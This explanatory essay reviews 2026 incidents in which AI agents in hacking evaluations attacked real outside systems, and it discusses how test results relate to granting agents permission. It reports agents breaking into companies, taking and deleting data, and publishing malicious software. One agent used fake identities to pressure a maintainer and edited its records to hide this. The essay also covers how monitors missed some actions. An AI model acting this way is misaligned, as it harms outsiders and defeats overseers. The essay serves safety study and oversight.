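Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a piece of secret text, the "flag". Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, supplied the test environments. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were connected to the internet. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

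OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident. After the disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and found three incidents across six runs. The review missed a group of runs that had also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, which found nothing else as serious.

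| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag on the intended target | Entered a real company's web application and took user data; in one run it also deleted an account | In the run studied most closely, the application stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the scenario suggested a route through a public software repository | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
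| An internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into one unrelated company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its token budget |

Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In six of the seven runs, the agent turned to outside systems only after it lost its target or failed to find the flag there. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it recognised that its target was unreachable, but another configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

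### A real company with a matching name

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its staff usually check that nobody is using an invented name, but this time they missed a little-known website. Irregular also says the instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the test network, while Anthropic says no prompt stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because instructions can give a target's addresses without restricting the agent to them.

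In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company, found the real website, and wrote in somewhat excited terms that it could reach the site from its workstation. It treated the site as part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name.

Neither fact is a permission. Only the company could have agreed to a break-in, and nobody had asked it.

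The prompt's false statement that the model had no internet connection made this mistake easier. If it had been true, everything the model could reach would have been part of the exercise, so the model had a reason to treat whatever it found as a target. The model should have stopped relying on the statement once it recognised the website as real.

Anthropic paused copies of the transcript at different points and asked the model about its situation. The model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. When asked what system it was attacking, it gave an average probability of 47% that the system belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise and 25% that it belonged to an unrelated real company. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorization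 and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it had no permission.

The researchers then replayed key moments of the transcript many times with small changes to what the model saw, a method called resampling.

| Change to the transcript | Any action against the company | Changes, scans or attempts to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
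| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about authorization made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none because the model already treated it as real. The comparison resembles tests of authorization checks that keep an action the same and change only the permission. It shows that this model responded to permission when someone raised the subject. But the model rarely raised it on its own, questioning who owned the site or whether it had permission to be there in only 1.5% of replays.

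The site's notice was less effective than the table's last column suggests. Most of the remaining 23% was reading, which can mean looking at a public page or at users' data. The exact rates should be treated with some caution because a language model graded the replays and each one began partway through a transcript, but the difference between the rows is more reliable than any single figure.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

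In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this reading, the models attacked real systems because their testers had wrongly told them that they could not reach any. The company also found it somewhat encouraging that the newest of the three models it had identified by then, the internal research model, stopped after it recognised a real system, while the oldest, Opus 4.7, kept attacking.

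By September, Anthropic regretted having used what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed. It also now found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could harm someone.

Much of the evidence concerns Mythos 5, which wrote throughout its run that the internet it was using was simulated. Researchers showed each result it had received to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident. Part of this gap could be reasonable, because nobody had told the copies that they had no internet access.

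When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, the researchers added signs that the repository was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. The model's behaviour here is harder to excuse, because a false belief that the environment was simulated can't explain it.

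An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by that route, but it still looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of replays.

The research model's decision to stop was also weaker evidence than it had seemed. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). But if the same reasoning carried over from one set of ten actions to the next, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

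The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The output included some signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. The case for biased reasoning doesn't depend on these results.

The two explanations are compatible. An open connection explains how the candidate actions could have real effects, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in an isolated environment. The models' faults help explain why they proposed such actions. An evaluator who scores the agent and the authorization check separately would record a failure for each.

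Outsiders have put more weight on the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) supports this view by reporting that models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Since three developers had the same kind of accident with one supplier, the supplier's set-up is an obvious possible cause.

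But the set-up can't explain why models respond differently to the same situation. Anthropic gave several models the transcript of Mythos 5 up to the point where it decided to publish. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, while the newer Opus 5 held back in all of them. The ranking also depends on the situation, since Opus 5 almost always went ahead at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript.

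Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The figure includes simulations in which the agent never came across an outside system, so it doesn't measure how often an agent that finds one will attack it. The company also didn't give a total number of incidents, and security experts criticise that omission in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

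### Attempts to reproduce the behaviour

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. The researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had the lowest rate at 12%.

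These rates don't estimate how often the original incidents would recur, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour and every task was impossible to complete within the rules. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the infrastructure or the people in it were fake, which was correct. Those actions harmed nobody, but they are worrying because Mythos 5 had reached the same conclusion about the real internet.

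The 82% is more troubling because the model in the exercise had a scope and went beyond it, whereas the prompts in the incidents stated none.

Anthropic partly attributes the high rate to a training decision it now regards as a mistake. It had tested early versions of tasks that were impossible by design and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy.

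In November 2026, the company published another set of tests, called Siren. *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that the researchers gave six models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful material just outside. Mythos 5 misused that material in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For the newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%.

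This looks like a large improvement, but the newest models also suspected a test more often. They mentioned the possibility in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models, according to *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. The researchers don't know how much of the caution comes from suspicion and how much from training. Newer models also don't always behave better. The recent posts of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) include a September report that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through shared software more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

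### An open connection and no stated limits

AISI had its own incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models attempted security challenges on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had arranged for the developers' safeguards to be off.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent.

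That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

AISI lists among the causes that nobody had told the agents to stay away from outsiders, and explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, which summarises the institute's technical report, also says that the agents had no explicit list of prohibited uses of the internet. But OpenAI said that both actions by its model used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden, as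 Country News reports. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the prompts varied between runs.

The actions were unauthorized even though AISI had not prohibited them. AISI had not opened the connection so that the agent could press a stranger to accept malicious code. It also had no right to permit this in any prompt, because the project belonged to other people.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because other agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. The institute is also unsure when, if ever, the agents recognised that they were acting on real people.

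Both Anthropic and AISI were investigating their own tests, so independent findings would be more credible. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI also planned a review by METR. METR does not appear to have published findings from either review by early December 2026. Its November report on Anthropic covered the use of AI in the company's research and was separate from the investigation of the incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

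### What the new rules would have prevented

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, and follows them itself.

Verified isolation would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. By default, the environment may connect only to the model, and the tester has to confirm this before every evaluation. This check has to include every machine the agent can reach, because in the research model's case the route to the internet ran through the target machines. A tester who checked only the agent's own machine could have concluded that it was offline.

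This rule alone wouldn't have helped AISI, because the institute wanted the connection. AISI is now building finer network controls for these tests and requires a justification each time it grants internet access. Even finer controls are limited, because permission to connect applies to a destination and not to a particular operation, as Exame notes. A site from which an agent downloads tools may also accept messages and code from it.

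Anthropic also requires every prompt to state the scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. This would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, which left the company alone in every replay with an operator's note. It might not have stopped Mythos 5. In another experiment, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
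|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

If an instruction loses more than half of its effect in three turns, a sentence at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end. But this comparison may understate how well stating the scope works, because the model was already pursuing its plan when the reminder arrived. An agent that knows the limits from the beginning might never form such a plan. The Siren tests are closer to this case. Clubic reports that a description of the sandbox and six rules for using it reduced boundary crossings by 68% to 96%, and brought the rate for the newest models down to about 2% or less. Mythos 5 still crossed the boundary in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

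A stated scope can also go out of date. Someone may register a website under a fictional company's name after the test's designers have checked the name, so Irregular now recommends checking names again before each run.

Anthropic asks testers to word a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the tester has left a connection open by mistake, whereas a false claim forbids nothing and gives the agent a reason to interpret a real website as a simulated one. This reasoning is convincing, but none of the replay experiments compares the two wordings directly, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

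Evaluators must also confirm that a task is solvable, because an agent that can't finish one as intended tends to look for other ways. For AISI, this check could have caught the prompts that made the challenge look impossible. It could also have caught the 24-hour limit on the research model's target, if the tester had compared the limit with the length of a run. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing a package was the intended solution to the Mythos 5 exercise. If it was, the environment needed a simulated repository, and a tester who worked through the solution in advance would have noticed that it led outside the environment.

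A check before the run couldn't have helped the early version of Opus 4.6, which broke its own target during the exercise and needed a working way to give up. In a replay experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the offer came later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. An exit is therefore most useful if the agent knows about it before it starts looking for alternatives.

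Live monitoring would have limited the damage in both organisations' tests. AISI's agents were active between 25 and 28 July before general security software detected unusual traffic, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour of that. A monitor on the agents themselves could have intervened on the first day. Anthropic has built one that blocks a suspicious call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

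Hacking tests are hard to monitor because most of what the agent is supposed to do looks like an attack. A monitor needs the test's scope to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Anthropic tested the check from Claude Code on the transcripts and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the check had instructions to allow.

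Letting a monitor read the agent's reasoning can help or hurt. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. The new rules call for monitoring the model's thinking as well as its actions, so evaluators who follow them should judge the actions once with the reasoning and once without it.

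## What a passed evaluation does and does not justify

Most test runs stay inside their sandbox and end with a score, and someone must then decide what the agent may do outside it. Suppose the office assistant makes no unauthorized change in 100 sandbox runs. Its owner may find this argument tempting:

1. The assistant passed its tests.
2. The company's real calendars are much like the test calendars.
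3. The assistant will therefore probably behave as well on the real calendars.
4. The assistant may therefore change the real calendars.

The first two lines, if true, support the third, which is a prediction. The fourth is a permission, which doesn't follow from a prediction, however reliable. It also requires that someone entitled to decide has agreed to let a system this reliable change those calendars. Often the argument doesn't even support the prediction, because the first two premises can be weaker than they look.

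### Whether the tested system is still the one in use

The assistant that passed was a particular model with a particular prompt, memory and set of tools. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats the model and its harness together as what a user authorizes. It classifies changes that can make an earlier grant of permission out of date. Most of these changes also weaken an earlier test result. The table applies some of the paper's classes to the office assistant.

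| What changes | Example | Why the old result may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The provider switches to a new model | A different model now chooses the actions |
| Capability | The assistant gets a tool for sending email | It can cause effects that the test didn't include |
| Delegation | It hands part of the work to a second agent | Nobody has tested the second agent |
| Task phase | It moves from drafting a notice to sending it | Mistakes are now harder to undo |
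| Trust context | It saves text from a stranger's email as a standing rule | An outsider can now influence its choices |

A new task phase is easy to miss because the agent's model and tools can stay the same. For example, comparing version numbers would not reveal that a coding agent had moved from editing a program to publishing it.

In *Evidence-Partitioned Autonomy Authorization for LLM Agents*, Plumb describes a strict remedy. The software files each piece of evidence under a twelve-part key, which includes the versions of the models and their prompts, and any change to the key voids the evidence. This is safe, but if the provider updates the model every month, the assistant has to build its record again every month.

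Shajari proposes a more selective rule, which separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies:

E*_t = {e : Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, X_t)}

Here E*_t is the evidence that counts at time t, and X_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A genuine test report on one model is still valid after the company installs another, but it may not apply to the new model. If the software has a record of what each piece of evidence depends on, it can re-examine only the evidence that a change could affect. As with selective checks at the commit point, it will miss any dependency that nobody recorded. Shajari describes finding unrecorded dependencies as an open research problem.

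### Operations that the test left out

A passed evaluation doesn't rule out unauthorized changes, even on the tasks it covers. If an agent makes none in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be almost 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence bound), or about 30 unauthorized changes in 1,000 real tasks. The evaluation also doesn't test tools that the agent had but never called, or parts of the system added later, such as the services that Microsoft's bank agent gained after its permission check had passed.

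Irreversible actions are especially hard to test. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that deploy agents, recommends a sandbox that mirrors the real environment but prevents irreversible actions. This is sensible, but it leaves the agent's owner with the weakest evidence about the actions that matter most. The playbook also says that a sandbox can't fully reproduce real conditions and that testers should allow for deceptive behaviour during the test.

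A sandbox can also look like a test to the model even when its designers think it closely resembles the real office. Anthropic's August assessment of its models, *Risk Report* (2026), lists as a limitation that the models may notice tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score overstates how well it will behave in real use.

### Results that a person or a check had filtered

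Many companies test an agent under supervision before letting it work alone. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 calendar changes, and a supervisor rejects 50 that nobody authorized and lets the other 950 through. The completed changes contain no errors, but without the supervisor, 5% of the changes would have been unauthorized.

Plumb's design includes a "selection-bias firewall", which excludes every action that a person approved from the evidence for letting the agent act alone, so the 950 successes would not count. That is stricter than necessary if the company logged all 1,000 proposals before the supervisor ruled on them, because the 5% rate can be calculated from the log. But an agent may propose different things once nobody is reviewing them, as Ray's comparisons of agents with and without a check showed. The trial best supports continuing with the same supervision.

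An agent can also produce some of the evidence used to judge it. Zhang and Zhang point out that tests, error rates and work histories often come from the same session that would gain from wider authority. A coding agent that writes its own tests, for example, could qualify for more access by writing easy ones. Zhang and Zhang would let such evidence influence how much of an existing grant is active at a given time, but for a stronger guarantee they require something the session can't produce with the authority it has, such as an independent evaluation or a fresh human signature.

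Plumb addresses the related problem that someone who knows how each action turned out could choose the flattering ones for review. The software randomly decides what to audit and records that decision before the outcome exists.

### The driving test and the licence

Someone could object that all this is too demanding. Permission has to be based on some evidence, and for a new agent, tests are often the best evidence available. An owner who ignored them and trusted a salesman would be reckless. A company could also announce in advance that any assistant that makes no unauthorized changes in 1,000 runs may manage the company's calendars. Under that rule, having permission seems to mean nothing more than having passed the test.

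An owner should look at test results before permitting an agent to act, and a bad result is usually reason enough to refuse. But when a company announces that an agent will be permitted to act once it passes a set number of test runs, the permission comes from that rule. The company could have required 10,000 runs, and it can withdraw the rule tomorrow without changing any test result.

Similarly, a driving examiner reports whether a learner met the standard, and a licensing authority issues the licence. Someone who drives well without a licence is still breaking the law, and a court can disqualify a driver whose skill hasn't changed. A licence also doesn't entitle a driver to take a neighbour's car without the neighbour's permission. People easily confuse passing the test with being licensed because a pass usually leads to a licence with little further thought.

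Passing an evaluation justifies less trust in an agent than passing a driving test justifies in a driver. The agent may be running on a new model the next day, whereas the driver is still the same person. Licensing also relies on drivers' fear of injury, fines and losing their jobs to keep them careful after the test. Shajari lists similar pressures on employees, including professional duties and reputation, and argues that agents do not inherently respond to them. The World Economic Forum compares taking on an agent to taking on a new employee, but only in structure, because agents have no clear legal status, moral responsibility or concern for their reputation.

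A flaw in one driver's judgment affects one car, whereas many of a company's agents may share a single model, and according to the playbook, a weakness in that model can spread to all of them at once. An agent's permission should therefore usually be narrower than a driving licence and expire sooner.

### A grant that evidence can narrow but not enlarge

Several designs let test results affect permission without turning a result into a permission. In Zhang and Zhang's, the user fixes a ceiling B, the set of effects the agent may ever cause under the grant. At time t, the software proposes a set of effects to allow, P_prop, and the agent gets only the part that lies within the ceiling:

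P_t = P_prop ∩ B

The software may shrink the active set at any time, but it may expand it only on the kind of evidence the grant specifies. Suppose the owner's ceiling covers single meetings on one team's calendars, and the assistant starts with only the organiser's calendar. After a good independent evaluation, the software may open the rest of the team's calendars. Even a perfect score on the whole company's calendars would not extend access beyond the team, because only a new grant can move the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang call the ceiling "a bound that no performance can move".

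The grant also lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid. If the provider installs a new model and the list doesn't include model changes, the software suspends the grant, even if every action the assistant requests is within B.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can cause effects beyond the ceilings users have set. The proof assumes that every effect passes through a monitor the agent can't alter, that the monitor never underestimates what an action will do, and that no sub-agent receives authority beyond those ceilings. Real systems often violate the first assumption, as the unguarded routes in earlier examples show. The proof also doesn't establish that an action within the ceilings is one the user would want.

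Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* puts a policy between the evidence and the authority. Effective authority is a function of five things:

A_eff = F(A, X_t, E*_t, C_t, P)

A is the ceiling, X_t and E*_t are the state and the applicable evidence as before, C_t is the set of claims that this evidence supports, and P is the policy of whoever authorizes the agent. For example, suppose a company has evaluated a trading agent in calm markets and lets it place live orders. When prices start to swing violently, the evaluation no longer applies, even though the agent has not changed. The policy may then restrict the agent to smaller orders or to recommendations. New evidence can restore the lost authority, but only up to A.

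Sources of evidence, such as testers, monitoring programs or other models, cannot grant permissions. Two owners can look at the same evidence about the same agent and allow it different things because their policies differ, which couldn't happen if a test result were itself a permission.

When an agent's authority is reduced, earlier approvals also become stale. Shajari's prototype assigns a number to each state of the agent's authority, so its gateway can reject a queued order that was approved before the reduction.

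### A written authorization with names on it

The World Economic Forum's version is a document that people fill in, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one use of an agent in one workflow, so an assistant that manages calendars and also answers customers needs two. It has seven sections:

| Section | What it records |
|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity, purpose and limits |
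| B | The workflow, users, systems and data |
| C | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions |
| D | The technical controls that enforce those limits |
| E | Test results, and the thresholds for release or wider authority |
| F | Monitoring, incidents and changes |
| G | Approvals, review dates and triggers for a new decision |

E and G must be kept separate because meeting the thresholds in E doesn't release the agent. The deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and a named risk owner, who accepts the risk, must also sign in G. To give the agent more authority later, they need new evidence and new signatures. A new tool, a wider scope or an incident can also trigger a new decision. The evidence in E must identify the exact configuration that produced it.

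The profile came out of workshops and interviews with practitioners, and the playbook reports no trial of whether the profile prevents accidents. Signing could become as automatic as clicking through permission prompts. But a signature, unlike a score, at least identifies a person who can be asked why she agreed.

### When a better score leads to less permission

Some tests check for abilities that make a system more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. These organisations were to use it to secure their software.

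This restriction limited who could use the model rather than which actions an agent could take, but the same reasoning applies. The model's skill was a reason both to keep it from the public and to give it to people defending important software. A rule that grants wider permission for higher scores would have led to the model's public release.

Anthropic later widened access even though the ability remained. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had restricted access because of the danger of misuse, and the safeguards changed that danger.

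According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November the company again paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up.

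### Who decides after a developer's tests

To change a calendar, an agent needs authorization from the company that deploys it, even after the developer releases the underlying model. Developers also have to use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, specifies who makes that decision.

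The record for the decision is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It contains test results, but also the safeguards in place, an analysis of the remaining risk and an explanation of whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy gives several people and bodies a part in the process:

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Internal experts | Assess the risks and draft the report |
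| The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models go ahead |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission | Receive the decision and the report; must approve the report if the case depends heavily on risks that other developers pose anyway |
| Outside reviewers | Read a fuller version and publish their own assessment |

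The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that matters to the overall risk. The trust can also request a review. The reviewers can criticise a decision in public, but the policy doesn't give them the power to stop it.

The same record can support different conclusions. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the August report and a large amount of other internal data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold.

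*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, though the company was uncertain. In a stock-market filing the next day, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, because of what it expected from future models. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so no test of a current model could have settled the matter alone.

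The policy also says that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind these reports, and that evidence they could have manipulated would then need very careful scrutiny. The August report already includes Claude's review of the report's risk assessment. That review may be useful, but by Zhang and Zhang's standard it shouldn't be the basis for giving Claude more authority.

Earlier versions of the policy left less to judgment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version tied each level of capability to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by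 thezvi, reproduces one critic's complaint that the new version abandons the commitment to slow down or stop alone. Either way, the test result leads to a pause only because the company has committed to pausing.

Tech Trenches objects to the whole arrangement because Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and outsiders can't check the dates of its pauses. Outside reviews address part of this objection, but Anthropic still makes the decision. Most of the people who would suffer from a wrong decision don't work for the company and have no say in what it decides.

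Amodei has proposed giving some of that power to governments. In a June essay, he compares advanced models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and argues that an agency like the US aviation regulator should be able to block or reverse a release. He wants mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November Amodei's proposal also covered training and use inside the company. Licensed outside organisations could run the tests, while regulators would hold the power to block. This would separate those who test a model from those who decide whether it can be released, which Anthropic's own policy does only in part.
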